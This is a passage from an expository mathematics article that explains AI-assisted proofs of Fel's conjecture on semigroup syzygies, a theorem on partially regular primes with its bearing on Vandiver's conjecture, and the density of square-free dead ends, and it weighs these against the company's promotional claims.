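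$$T_0=1,\qquad T_1=\frac{\sigma_1}{2},\qquad T_2=\frac{3\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2}{12},\qquad T_3=\frac{\sigma_1(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2)}{8}.$$

$T_n$ has a more intuitive description, which follows from a formula in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials* (Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono, 2025). If the numbers $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are chosen at random between 0 and 1, then $T_n$ is the average value of $(d_1u_1+\cdots+d_mu_m)^n$. For $\langle3,5\rangle$, $T_1$ is the average of $3u_1+5u_2$, which is $1.5+2.5=4$, or $\sigma_1/2$.

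Write $T_n(\sigma)$ for the polynomial as it stands and $T_n(\delta)$ for the same polynomial with each $\sigma_k$ replaced by $\delta_k$. Fel's conjecture is that for every semigroup and every $p\ge0$,

$$K_p=\sum_{r=0}^{p}\binom pr G_r\,T_{p-r}(\sigma)+\frac{2^{p+1}\,T_{p+1}(\delta)}{p+1},$$

where $\binom pr$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ objects from $p$.

For $\langle3,5\rangle$ and $p=0$, the right-hand side is $G_0+2T_1(\delta)=4+3.5=7.5$. For $p=1$ it is

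$$G_1+T_1(\sigma)G_0+2T_2(\delta)=14+4\cdot4+2\cdot\frac{3(3.5)^2+8.25}{12}=14+16+7.5=37.5.$$

Both values match those from the syzygy degree.

### Fel's evidence

Fel had derived $K_0$ to $K_3$ by successive substitution and reached $K_6$ with the computer algebra program Mathematica. In his results, the factors multiplying $G_0$ in $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ were exactly $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, and the pattern continued up to $K_6$. Beyond that point he met "enormous technical difficulties". (Chen and colleagues misprint one denominator when they quote $K_3$, giving 12 where Fel has 4, but their proof does not use any of these early cases.)

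Fel wanted the $K_p$ partly to show that the gap power sums are not independent. For example, suppose that $S$ has three generators and lacks the symmetry between gaps and members found in $\langle3,5\rangle$, where subtracting the gaps from 7 gives the members 6, 5, 3 and 0. Then $G_0$, $G_1$, $G_2$ and the generators determine $G_3$. Fel stated a general result of this kind assuming his conjecture was true, and the proof removes that assumption.

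The calculation became so hard because he repeatedly differentiated the Hilbert numerator and set $z=1$. The $r$-th derivative of $z^c$ at $z=1$ is $c(c-1)\cdots(c-r+1)$, but the formula needs $c^r$. Converting one into the other requires coefficients called Stirling numbers, and each new $K_p$ requires all the earlier ones. The derivatives of a product of $m$ polynomials also get longer at every step.

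### Exponential generating functions

The proof avoids the conversion by replacing $z$ with $e^t$. The $r$-th derivative of $e^{ct}$ at $t=0$ is simply $c^r$. Equivalently,

$$e^{ct}=1+ct+c^2\frac{t^2}{2!}+c^3\frac{t^3}{3!}+\cdots,$$

so this one function holds all the powers of $c$ at once.

In general, the exponential generating function of a sequence $a_0,a_1,a_2,\dots$ is the power series

$$a_0+a_1t+a_2\frac{t^2}{2!}+a_3\frac{t^3}{3!}+\cdots.$$

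Multiplying the coefficient of $t^n$ by $n!$ gives $a_n$. The series need not converge, because the proof only involves adding, multiplying and comparing coefficients.

For $\langle3,5\rangle$, let $\Phi(z)=z+z^2+z^4+z^7$ be the polynomial whose exponents are the gaps. Substituting $z=e^t$ gives $e^t+e^{2t}+e^{4t}+e^{7t}$, the exponential generating function of the gap power sums $G_n=1+2^n+4^n+7^n$. The same substitution turns $1-Q(z)=z^{15}$ into $e^{15t}$, the exponential generating function of the alternating sums of syzygy degrees $C_n=15^n$. For any semigroup, $\Phi(e^t)$ and $1-Q(e^t)$ are the exponential generating functions of $G_n$ and $C_n$, respectively.

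Multiplication explains the binomial coefficients in Fel's formula. If two series have entries $a_n$ and $b_n$, the entries of their product are

$$\sum_{r=0}^n\binom nr a_{n-r}b_r.$$

The first part of the conjectured formula has this shape, with $T_n(\sigma)$ and $G_n$ as the two sequences. So it should come from multiplying $\Phi(e^t)$ by a series for the $T_n$.

### The series A and B

That series is easy to find from the description of $T_n$ as an average. The average of $e^{dut}$ over all $u$ between 0 and 1 is $(e^{dt}-1)/(dt)$. Since the $u_i$ are independent, the averages multiply, and the exponential generating function of $T_n(\sigma)$ is

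$$A(t)=\prod_{i=1}^m\frac{e^{d_it}-1}{d_it}.$$

Now look at the denominator of the Hilbert series, $P(z)=(1-z^{d_1})\cdots(1-z^{d_m})$. After the substitution its factors are $1-e^{d_it}$, the numerators in $A(t)$ with their signs reversed. Hence

$$P(e^t)=(-1)^mD\,t^mA(t).$$

The $T_n$ therefore enter through the denominator of the Hilbert series, which depends only on the generators.

The second part of Fel's formula contains $\delta_k=(\sigma_k-1)/2^k$. The $2^k$ in the denominator corresponds to halving every number, which divides $T_n$ by $2^n$ because $T_n$ has degree $n$. The factor $2^{p+1}$ in the formula cancels this, so the second part equals $T_{p+1}(\sigma-1)/(p+1)$, where $\sigma-1$ means subtracting 1 from each $\sigma_k$.

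Subtracting 1 has the same effect as removing a coin of value 1 from the list, since $3^k+5^k-1=3^k+5^k-1^k$. There is no such coin in $\langle3,5\rangle$, but the algebra still works, because the logarithm of $A(t)$ is a sum of fixed multiples of $\sigma_kt^k$. Subtracting 1 from every $\sigma_k$ thus divides $A(t)$ by the factor that a coin of value 1 would contribute, $(e^t-1)/t$. The exponential generating function of $T_n(\sigma-1)$ is

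$$B(t)=\frac{t}{e^t-1}\,A(t).$$

The fraction $t/(e^t-1)$ is the exponential generating function of the Bernoulli numbers, which also underlie the theorem on partially regular primes. AxiomProver's formal proof uses Mathlib's file on these numbers, as Adam Topaz found in the forum discussion that Nguyễn started.

### The identity behind the proof

The argument begins with a trivial fact. Every non-negative integer is either a member of $S$ or a gap, so

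$$H(z)+\Phi(z)=1+z+z^2+\cdots=\frac1{1-z}.$$

Writing $H=Q/P$ and solving for the numerator gives

$$1-Q(z)=1-\frac{P(z)}{1-z}+\Phi(z)P(z).$$

Every expression here is a polynomial, including the fraction, because each factor of $P(z)$ is divisible by $1-z$. It is therefore safe to put $z=e^t$, although the infinite sum $1+z+z^2+\cdots$ would make no sense there. Chen and colleagues then express $P$ through $A$ and $B$ and obtain, as their Lemma 4.7,

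$$1-Q(e^t)=1+(-1)^mD\Big(t^{m-1}B(t)+t^mA(t)\,\Phi(e^t)\Big).$$

For $\langle3,5\rangle$ the identity is

$$e^{15t}=1+15\Big(t\,B(t)+t^2A(t)\,(e^t+e^{2t}+e^{4t}+e^{7t})\Big),$$

and the first terms of the three series on the right are

$$A(t)=1+4t+\cdots,\qquad B(t)=1+3.5t+7.5t^2+\cdots,\qquad \Phi(e^t)=4+14t+\cdots.$$

Comparing the coefficients of $t^2$ gives $15^2/2=15\,(3.5+4)$, and comparing those of $t^3$ gives $15^3/6=15\,(7.5+14+16)$. Dividing both equations by 15 gives the two earlier checks, $7.5=4+3.5$ and $37.5=14+16+7.5$.

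The general case works in the same way. On the left, the coefficient of $t^{m+p}$ is $C_{m+p}/(m+p)!$. On the right, the factors $t^{m-1}$ and $t^m$ mean that one needs the coefficient of $t^{p+1}$ in $B(t)$ and that of $t^p$ in $A(t)\Phi(e^t)$. This gives

$$\frac{C_{m+p}}{(m+p)!}=(-1)^mD\left(\frac{T_{p+1}(\sigma-1)}{(p+1)!}+\frac1{p!}\sum_{r=0}^p\binom pr T_{p-r}(\sigma)\,G_r\right).$$

Multiplying both sides by $(-1)^mp!/D$ turns the left-hand side into $K_p$ and the right-hand side into Fel's formula, which completes the proof.

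Two power series are equal only if all their coefficients agree, so the identity contains every case of the conjecture. Each $p$ corresponds to one coefficient, and no case depends on an earlier one. The lower coefficients also give Fel's 2017 theorem. The bracket contributes nothing below $t^{m-1}$, so $C_0=1$ and the other $C_n$ in that range are zero. At $t^{m-1}$ it contributes the constant term of $B(t)$, which is 1.

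Most of these ingredients were already in print. Fel's paper contains the equation $H+\Phi=1/(1-z)$ and a formula for $Q$ that follows from it. The product $A(t)$ follows from the work of Amdeberhan and colleagues. Rubinstein's *A New Class of Relations for Homogeneous Symmetric Polynomials* (2025) lists $(e^t-1)/t$ as the generating function behind the $T_n$. The proof combines them through the substitution $z=e^t$.

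### Why the proof needs so little about syzygies

Algebraists usually use a minimal free resolution to study syzygies. They find a smallest set of relations from which all the others follow, then a smallest set of relations among those, and continue layer by layer. The number of syzygies in each layer is a Betti number. These numbers can be hard to control and may even depend on which number system the coefficients come from, according to the survey *Betti numbers for numerical semigroup rings* (2018).

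Fel's sums need less information than this. The series $H(z)$ depends only on the members of $S$, and the denominator depends only on the generators, so $Q(z)$ is the same whichever number system the coefficients come from. If changing the number system adds a syzygy of the same degree to each of two neighbouring layers, their terms have opposite signs and cancel in $Q$ and in every $C_r$.

Chen and colleagues therefore define $C_r$ directly from the polynomial $1-Q(z)$ by multiplying each coefficient by the $r$-th power of its exponent and adding the results. They call this definition "somewhat ad hoc" because it doesn't use Betti numbers. It is enough for the conjecture and requires only polynomials and power series, which Mathlib already covers well. The proof assumes the standard theorem that connects this definition to actual syzygies, which states that $Q$ is the alternating sum of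 their degrees.

The formula concerns only alternating sums, so it does not determine how many syzygies each layer contains or which degrees have cancelled.

### The connection with Ramanujan

The polynomials $T_n$ also appear in a quite different part of mathematics. In what is now known as his lost notebook, Srinivasa Ramanujan started from the series $1-3q+5q^3-7q^6+\cdots$, whose coefficients are the odd numbers with alternating signs. He raised every coefficient to the power $2n+1$, divided the result by the original series and called the quotient $U_{2n}$. For $n=1$ this gives

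$$U_2=\frac{1-27q+125q^3-343q^6+\cdots}{1-3q+5q^3-7q^6+\cdots}.$$

He expressed the first few of these quotients in terms of the Eisenstein series $E_2,E_4,E_6$, which are standard power series whose coefficients come from sums of powers of divisors. For example,

$$U_4=\frac{5E_2^2-2E_4}{3},\qquad\text{while}\qquad T_4=\frac{\sigma_1^4}{16}+\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2}{8}+\frac{5\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_4}{240}.$$

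The numerator of the last fraction in $T_4$ has the same coefficients as $U_4$, 5 and $-2$. Likewise, $T_6$ and $U_6$ share the coefficients 35, $-42$ and 16.

Amdeberhan and colleagues proved in July 2025 that this continues for all $n$. Let $\widetilde U_{2k}$ be the polynomial that results from replacing $E_2,E_4,E_6,\dots$ in $U_{2k}$ with $\sigma_2,\sigma_4,\sigma_6,\dots$. Then

$$T_n=\frac{1}{(n+1)2^n}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\binom{n+1}{2k+1}\sigma_1^{\,n-2k}\,\widetilde U_{2k}.$$

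This is because both families come from expanding the same kind of exponential, with the same coefficients built from Bernoulli numbers, except that one expansion contains Eisenstein series where the other contains power sums. The formula also shows that $T_n$ never involves $\sigma_3,\sigma_5$ or any later odd power sum, which is hard to see from Fel's definition.

This connection helped Amdeberhan and colleagues prove two other conjectures of Fel's about the $T_n$. One relates them to the number of ways to pay a given amount with given coins. The coefficients of that number's polynomial part come from the $T_n$ by reversing the signs of the even power sums. The other gives each odd-numbered $T_n$ in terms of $T_1$ and the even-numbered ones before it. Its first case is $T_3=3T_1T_2-2T_1^3$.

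The conjecture about syzygies appears as an open problem in the same paper. Axiom Math said the February proof settled a conjecture "linking syzygies to Ramanujan's identities", which overstates Ramanujan's role. His series are related to the polynomials in Fel's formula, but that relation was known seven months before the announcement. Chen and colleagues describe it as background that "will not be used in our proof".

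## What does the theorem on partially regular primes say, and how is it proved?

The Bernoulli numbers, whose generating function $t/(e^t-1)$ appears in the proof of Fel's conjecture, first came up in formulas for sums of powers. The first $N$ squares and the first $N$ fourth powers add up to

$$\frac{N^3}{3}+\frac{N^2}{2}+\frac N6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{N^5}{5}+\frac{N^4}{2}+\frac{N^3}{3}-\frac{N}{30}.$$

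The coefficient of $N$ in the formula for $2k$-th powers is the Bernoulli number $B_{2k}$, so $B_2=1/6$ and $B_4=-1/30$. The next few are

$$B_6=\tfrac1{42},\quad B_8=-\tfrac1{30},\quad B_{10}=\tfrac5{66},\quad B_{12}=-\tfrac{691}{2730},\quad B_{14}=\tfrac76,\quad B_{16}=-\tfrac{3617}{510}.$$

The theorem concerns the primes that divide the numerators of these fractions in lowest terms. The numerators soon become very large. The numerator of $B_{32}$, ignoring the sign, is 7,709,321,041,217, which is 37 times 208,360,028,141.

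### Regular primes and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer attacked the case where $n$ is an odd prime $p$ by factoring the left-hand side. With the complex number $\zeta=e^{2\pi i/p}$, whose $p$-th power is 1,

$$x^p+y^p=(x+y)(x+\zeta y)(x+\zeta^2y)\cdots(x+\zeta^{p-1}y).$$

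If two positive whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a $p$-th power, then each of them is a $p$-th power, because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Kummer wanted to apply the same reasoning to the factors above. But unique factorization can fail in larger number systems. Among the numbers $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, for example, 6 factors both as $2\cdot3$ and as $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$.

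The ideal class group, a finite group attached to the number system, measures this failure. It has only one element if factorization is unique. Kummer found that his argument still works as long as $p$ does not divide the number of elements, and such primes are called regular. For $p=23$ the group has 3 elements, so unique factorization fails but 23 is regular. For $p=37$ it has 37 elements, so the argument breaks down.

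In 1850 Kummer showed that a prime $p$ is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of $B_2,B_4,\dots,B_{p-3}$, so one can test for regularity without computing the class group. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

Fermat's Last Theorem no longer depends on any of this, since Andrew Wiles published a proof for all exponents in 1995. Both arguments have now been formalized in Lean. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) covers the regular case, and *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude formalized the full theorem.

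Regular primes seem to be more common than irregular ones. Hart, Harvey and Ong (2016), in *Irregular primes to two billion*, tested all 105,097,564 odd primes below $2^{31}$ and found that 60.659% were regular. It is hard to prove that regular primes are in the majority for all primes. K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, but as of 2016 nobody knew whether there are infinitely many regular ones.

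A simple probability argument predicts almost exactly this figure. Suppose that $p$ divides each numerator with probability $1/p$, as if the numerators were random. There are $(p-3)/2$ of them to avoid, so the chance of avoiding them all is

$$\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)^{(p-3)/2}\longrightarrow e^{-1/2}\approx0.60653.$$

### What partial regularity requires

The February theorem asks for less than regularity, since $p$ only has to avoid the numerators in an initial stretch. Choose a number $\alpha$ greater than $1/2$ and let

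$$M(p)=\left\lfloor\frac{\sqrt p}{(\log p)^\alpha}\right\rfloor,$$

where log is the natural logarithm. A prime $p$ is partially regular if it does not divide the numerator of $B_{2k}$ for any $2k$ up to $M(p)$. (For very small primes the stretch also stops at $p-3$.) A larger $\alpha$ makes the stretch shorter and the condition weaker.

The stretch is a tiny part of the full range. For a prime near $10^{12}$ and $\alpha=1$, $M$ is about 36,000, so the stretch involves about 18,000 numerators, while full regularity involves about 500 billion.

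Many irregular primes are therefore partially regular. With $\alpha=1$:

| Prime $p$ | First Bernoulli number whose numerator $p$ divides | $M(p)$ | Partially regular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | $B_{32}$ | 1 | Yes |
| 691 | $B_{12}$ | 4 | Yes |
| 3,617 | $B_{16}$ | 7 | Yes |
| 43,867 | $B_{18}$ | 19 | No |
| 2,294,797 | $B_{24}$ | 103 | No |

The primes 37 and 691 pass for every permitted $\alpha$, because $M$ is at most 3 for 37 and at most 10 for 691. Whether 3,617 passes depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.6$, $M(3617)$ is 17, so the stretch includes $B_{16}$ and 3,617 fails.

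The most irregular prime that Hart and colleagues found, 1,767,218,027, divides nine of the numerators in its full range. The first of the nine is the numerator of $B_{63562190}$, whose index is far above $M$, which is at most about 9,100, so this prime is also partially regular.

The theorem states that for each $\alpha>1/2$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for all large enough $X$,

$$\#\{p\le X: p\text{ is not partially regular}\}\le C\,\frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}}.$$

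There are about $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$, so the share of exceptions is at most a constant times $(\log X)^{1-2\alpha}$, which shrinks to zero because $\alpha$ is greater than $1/2$.

### Counting the exceptions

The proof bounds the number of exceptions without identifying them. For example, a prime that fails somewhere from $B_2$ to $B_{24}$ must divide one of the twelve numerators in that range, and only twelve primes do. Of these, 5, 7 and 11 don't count as failures, because they divide only the numerators of $B_{10}$, $B_{14}$ and $B_{22}$ respectively, which lie beyond $B_{p-3}$ in each case. The only primes that fail in this range are therefore the other nine: 103, 131, 283, 593, 617, 691, 3,617, 43,867 and 2,294,797.

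In the theorem the stretch gets longer as $p$ grows. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues fix $X$ and use the stretch that belongs to $X$ itself, $m=M(X)$, for every prime up to $X$. The function $\sqrt t/(\log t)^\alpha$ increases once $t$ is above $e^{2\alpha}$, so this stretch is at least as long as the one each prime needs, apart from a few small primes that don't affect the result. Every other exception up to $X$ then divides the product

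$$P_m=\big|\mathrm{num}(B_2)\,\mathrm{num}(B_4)\cdots\mathrm{num}(B_{2m})\big|.$$

(Stopping at $B_m$ would be enough, but the extra factors change only the constant.) The problem is now to bound the number of different primes that can divide $P_m$, which depends on how large $P_m$ is.

Leonhard Euler's formula gives the size of a Bernoulli number:

$$|B_{2k}|=\frac{2\,(2k)!}{(2\pi)^{2k}}\left(1+\frac1{2^{2k}}+\frac1{3^{2k}}+\cdots\right).$$

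The sum in brackets is less than 2. To get from the size of the fraction to the size of its numerator, one also needs the denominator. By the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, the denominator of $B_{2k}$ is the product of all primes $\ell$ for which $\ell-1$ divides $2k$. For $B_{12}$ these are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and their product is 2,730. All of these primes are different and none is greater than $2k+1$, so the denominator is at most $(2k+1)!$. Hence

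$$|\mathrm{num}(B_{2k})|\le\frac{4\,(2k)!\,(2k+1)!}{(2\pi)^{2k}}.$$

Since $\log(n!)$ is at most $n\log n$, the logarithm of this numerator is at most a constant times $k\log(2k)$. Multiplying the numerators adds their logarithms, and $1+2+\cdots+m$ is about $m^2/2$. So $\log P_m$ is at most a constant times $m^2\log m$.

The size of a number limits how many different prime factors it can have. The smallest number with six is $2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13=30030$, so anything below 30,030 has at most five. In general, the product of the first $t$ primes has a logarithm of about $t\log t$, so a large number $n$ has at most a constant times $\log n/\log\log n$ different prime factors. Chen and colleagues derive this from the prime number theorem, which puts the number of primes up to $X$ at about $X/\log X$.

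For $n=P_m$, the top of this fraction is at most a constant times $m^2\log m$. The bottom is at least $\log m$, because the last numerator alone makes $\log P_m$ larger than $m\log m$ once $m$ is large. The factors of $\log m$ cancel, leaving at most a constant times $m^2$ different primes. Since $m$ is at most $\sqrt X/(\log X)^\alpha$, $m^2$ is at most $X/(\log X)^{2\alpha}$, which is the bound in the theorem.

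### Why the method stops near the square root

The count bounds the number of exceptions by about $m^2$. This is useful only while $m^2$ is small compared with the number of primes up to $X$, which is about $X/\log X$, so $m$ must stay well below $\sqrt{X/\log X}$. At $\alpha=1/2$, $m^2$ is of the same order as $X/\log X$, and the bound no longer shows that exceptions become rare.

The proof goes no further because it uses only the size of the numerators. Size alone does not rule out that each numerator is a product of many different primes just below $X$. Going further would require ruling this out, which takes some information about how the numerators factor.

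The true number of exceptions is probably far smaller than the theorem's bound. If $p$ divides each numerator with probability $1/p$, the chance that it divides one of the first $M/2$ is about $M/(2p)$. For $\alpha=1$, the sum of these chances over the 37.6 billion primes up to $10^{12}$ gives an expected number of exceptions below 2,000. The theorem's bound with $C=10$, which is $10X/(\log X)^2$, gives 13 billion.

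The same reasoning suggests that almost all primes would pass even with a stretch as long as $p/\log p$, but not with one that covers a fixed share of the range. With $M=p/2$, for example, about 22% of primes should fail.

### The constant 10

In the main run, AxiomProver proved the theorem without hints. In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the system extra resources, including a Lean formalization of the prime number theorem maintained by Alex Kontorovich, which the system did not need. In one of these experiments it found that $C=10$ works for every $\alpha$ above $1/2$, and the authors added this to the paper as a remark. The project's package page lists the Lean files for this stronger version separately from those of the main run.

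It is not surprising that one constant works for every $\alpha$, because the constants that multiply $m^2$ in the written proof do not depend on $\alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$ does affect how large $X$ must be before the bound applies. The run added an explicit value for the constant.

The number 10 is also far from the best possible, since any constant above $1/8$ works for large enough $X$. The product of the numerators up to $B_m$ has a logarithm of about $\tfrac14m^2\log m$, and each exception close to $X$ accounts for about $\log X$ of this total. Since $\log m$ is less than half of $\log X$, there are at most about $m^2/8$ such exceptions. There are too few primes below $X^{0.99}$ to affect this estimate, and the same is true for any fixed exponent below 1. This version of the count doesn't need the prime number theorem either.

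### Vandiver's conjecture

The paper's main application is to a conjecture that Kummer made in 1849, now usually named after Harry Vandiver. The conjecture concerns the part of the class group that makes a prime $p$ irregular, which consists of the elements whose order is a power of $p$.

The number system generated by $\zeta$ has $p-1$ symmetries, each replacing $\zeta$ by a power $\zeta^a$. These symmetries split this part of the class group into $p-1$ pieces, numbered from 0 to $p-2$. On piece $i$, the symmetry with exponent $a$ acts as multiplication by a number congruent to $a^i$ modulo $p$. A piece is trivial if it contains only the identity element, and a prime is regular if all its pieces are trivial. Vandiver's conjecture is that the even-numbered pieces are trivial for every odd prime.

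Bernoulli numbers control the odd-numbered pieces directly. According to the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, piece $p-2k$ is nontrivial exactly when $p$ divides the numerator of $B_{2k}$. A reflection theorem of Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt then connects the two halves, because if the even piece $2k$ is nontrivial, so is the odd piece $p-2k$. Together they give

$$p\nmid\mathrm{num}(B_{2k})\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{piece }p-2k\text{ is trivial}\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{piece }2k\text{ is trivial}.$$

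So for almost every prime, the even pieces $2,4,\dots$ up to $M(p)$ are trivial. The first implication is the half of the Herbrand–Ribet theorem that Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932. Ken Ribet's harder converse from 1976 is not needed. AxiomProver proved only the statement about Bernoulli numbers, and the paper cites existing theorems about class groups.

Axiom Math called the result a "Partial Vandiver Conjecture", but it covers only a vanishing share of the even pieces covered by the full conjecture. Hart and colleagues had already verified the full conjecture for every prime below $2^{31}$.

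The pieces it covers are also unlikely to contain a counterexample. *Irregular primes to 163 million* (2009) describes a probability argument by Lawrence Washington, which assumes that when $p$ divides the numerator of $B_{2k}$, the corresponding even piece is nontrivial with probability $1/p$. The expected number of counterexamples among primes up to $x$ then grows like $\tfrac12\log\log x$, so raising $x$ from $2^{31}$ to $10^{100}$ adds only about 1.2.

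Under the same assumptions, the expected number of counterexamples above $2^{31}$ among the pieces in the February result is less than one millionth. Any counterexample would most likely involve a much larger $2k$, where the theorem does not apply.

### Other consequences

Chen and colleagues also list consequences outside class groups. One concerns the sum $1^{2k}+2^{2k}+\cdots+(p-1)^{2k}$. By a classical result, this sum is congruent to $pB_{2k}$ modulo $p^2$ whenever $p$ is greater than $2k+1$, whether or not $p$ is partially regular. If $p$ is partially regular, then $p^2$ does not divide the sum for any $2k$ in the stretch. For example, with $p=7$ and $2k=2$ the sum is 91, which is divisible by 7 but not by 49.

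The theorem also has a consequence for congruences like one of Ramanujan's, which involves the coefficient $\tau(n)$ of $q^n$ in the power series $q(1-q)^{24}(1-q^2)^{24}(1-q^3)^{24}\cdots$. Modulo 691, $\tau(n)$ is congruent to the sum of the 11th powers of the divisors of $n$. For example, $\tau(2)=-24$ and $1+2^{11}=2049$, which differ by $2073=3\cdot691$. The prime 691 appears because it divides the numerator of $B_{12}$, and 12 is the weight of this power series, a number that describes how the series behaves under certain changes of variable. The theorem implies that for almost every prime $p$, there is no congruence of this kind modulo $p$ in any weight up to $M(p)$.

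The theorem has no new consequence for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles has already proved. Partial regularity would not be enough for Kummer's earlier argument, which requires that $p$ divide none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers $B_2, B_4, \ldots, B_{p-3}$.

### Is the theorem new?

Nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier proof of the theorem, which its authors believed to be new. But the argument is short and uses old ingredients, so a specialist who wanted this estimate could have derived it in an afternoon. The lack of an earlier paper may mean only that nobody had looked for the estimate.

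However, mathematicians had already asked where in the range the divisible numerators lie. Holden's *Distribution of Values of Real Quadratic Zeta Functions* mentions a conjecture by K. Wooldridge, who wrote a thesis on related topics in 1975. The conjecture is that the ratios $2k/p$, for all pairs $(p, 2k)$ in which $p$ divides the numerator of $B_{2k}$, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Computations suggest that there is on average about half a pair per prime. If so, Wooldridge's conjecture would imply much more than the February theorem. Only about 1% of the pairs would have a ratio below 0.01, so at most about 0.5% of primes could fail on a stretch of length $p/100$. The same argument works for any smaller fraction, so almost all primes would pass on every stretch whose length becomes negligible compared with $p$. The February paper does not mention the conjecture, but it proves a small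 part of what the conjecture would imply, without assuming that the numerators behave randomly.

Axiom Math introduced the theorem as "A 350-year-old question", a reference to Fermat, but AxiomProver answered a much more recent and more modest question. The company also called the proof "far from a one-liner". That is fair if one includes the theorems of Herbrand and Leopoldt, but the part that AxiomProver proved essentially compares the size of a product with the number of primes that can divide it.

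## How rare are "dead ends" among square-free numbers, and why was the answer not new?

A digit walk starts from a whole number and appends one digit at a time on the right. In a square-free walk, every number must be square-free. One such walk begins 2, 21, 210, 2101, 21010. It could not have gone from 2 to 20 or from 210 to 2100, because 20 and 2100 are multiples of 4. A square-free number $N$ is a dead end if none of $10N, 10N+1,\dots,10N+9$ is square-free, so the walk has to stop there.

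### The independence model

Miller, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory Sequences* whether such a walk can go on forever. They had started with primes, where no walk from a one-digit prime is longer than eight numbers. Primes become scarcer as numbers get longer, but the share of square-free numbers stays close to $6/\pi^2$, about 61%. They therefore conjectured that an endless walk exists along the square-free numbers but not along the primes.

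To see what to expect, they used a random model in which each appended number is square-free with probability $p=6/\pi^2$, independently of all the others. The chance that all ten digits fail is then

$$(1-p)^{10}\approx8.58\times10^{-5}.$$

Multiplying by $p$, the chance that $N$ itself is square-free, gives a predicted dead-end density of about $5.2\times10^{-5}$, or one integer in 19,000. In the model, a walk that survives its first step can almost certainly continue. The chance that every walk from a given square-free number eventually stops is $8.595\times10^{-5}$, barely more than the chance of stopping at once.

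This assumes that the walker can look ahead and choose good digits. Miller and colleagues also proved that a walker who starts with no digits and appends random ones gets between 2.6 and 2.8 digits on average before the number stops being square-free.

They knew that independence was only an approximation. Among numbers up to a million, they found that a random digit gives a square-free number about 63.1% of the time if the number before it was square-free, and about 57.1% of the time if it was not. Although this correction looks small, the model's prediction for ten failures at once is about 40,000 times higher than the true density of $1.317\times10^{-9}$ from the February theorem.

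### Why the model fails

The ten candidates are consecutive integers, so any two of them differ by at most 9. If $p^2$ divides two of them, it also divides their difference, which is impossible for a prime $p\ge7$ because $p^2$ is at least 49. The square of each such prime therefore rules out at most one digit.

The squares of the smaller primes are not much more effective:

- 25 is also greater than 9, so it rules out at most one digit. This is 0 if $N$ is a multiple of 5, and 5 if $N$ ends in 2 or 7.
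- 9 rules out exactly one digit. It could only rule out two if they were 0 and 9, but then 9 would divide $N$, which is square-free.
- 4 rules out 2 and 6 if $N$ is odd, and 0, 4 and 8 if $N$ is even.

In the model, each candidate has about a 39% chance of failing. Most of that chance comes from multiples of 4 or 9, and the model allows all ten candidates to be such multiples at once.

Miller and colleagues gave 231,546,210,170,694,222 as an example of a dead end. Eight different prime squares are needed to block its ten digits:

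| Prime square | Digits it rules out |
|---|---|
| $2^2=4$ | 0, 4, 8 |
| $3^2=9$ | 6 |
| $5^2=25$ | 5 |
| $7^2=49$ | 3 |
| $11^2=121$ | 1 |
| $13^2=169$ | 7 |
| $17^2=289$ | 9 |
| $19^2=361$ | 2 |

The squares 4, 9 and 25 can rule out at most five digits between them. When they do, the other five digits must each be ruled out by the square of a different prime, 7 or larger. About one integer in 36 has the right remainders for 4, 9 and 25 to rule out five digits, and only about one in 24 million of those is a dead end. Nearly nine in ten dead ends are of this kind, and these all end in 2. The rest need the squares of at least six primes from 7 upwards.

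### Base 2 in full

The February theorem covers every base $b\ge2$, with $bN+d$ in place of $10N+d$. The base 2 case is simple enough to work out by hand and uses most of the ideas in the proof.

In base 2, the only possible extensions of $N$ are $2N$ and $2N+1$. If $N$ is odd and square-free, $2N$ is square-free, so $N$ is not a dead end. If $N$ is even, $2N$ is divisible by 4 and so is not square-free. The dead ends are therefore the even square-free numbers $N$ for which $2N+1$ is not square-free. For 2, 6, 10 and 14, $2N+1$ is 5, 13, 21 and 29, all square-free. The next even square-free number is 22, which is 10110 in binary. Neither of its extensions, 101100 ($44=4\cdot11$) and 101101 ($45=9\cdot5$), is square-free, so 22 is the smallest dead end.

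To find the density, first count all even square-free numbers. Such a number must leave remainder 2 modulo 4, which is one remainder out of four. For each odd prime $p$ it must also avoid remainder 0 modulo $p^2$. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders modulo different prime squares occur in every combination equally often, so the shares multiply:

$$\frac14\prod_{p\ \text{odd}}\Big(1-\frac1{p^2}\Big)=\frac14\cdot\frac8{\pi^2}=\frac2{\pi^2}\approx0.2026.$$

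Then subtract those for which $2N+1$ is square-free as well. The condition modulo 4 stays the same, because $2N+1$ is odd. But each odd prime now forbids two remainders modulo $p^2$, one that makes $N$ divisible by $p^2$ and one that does the same for $2N+1$. For $p=3$, these are 0 and 4 modulo 9. The density of dead ends in base 2 is therefore

$$\frac2{\pi^2}-\frac14\prod_{p\ \text{odd}}\Big(1-\frac2{p^2}\Big)\approx0.2026-0.1613=0.0413.$$

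Four numbers up to 100 are dead ends (22, 58, 62 and 94), close to what this density predicts. The independence model gives $p(1-p)^2\approx0.093$, more than twice the true value. The error is much smaller than in base 10 because only two candidates have to fail.

### The proof for ten digits

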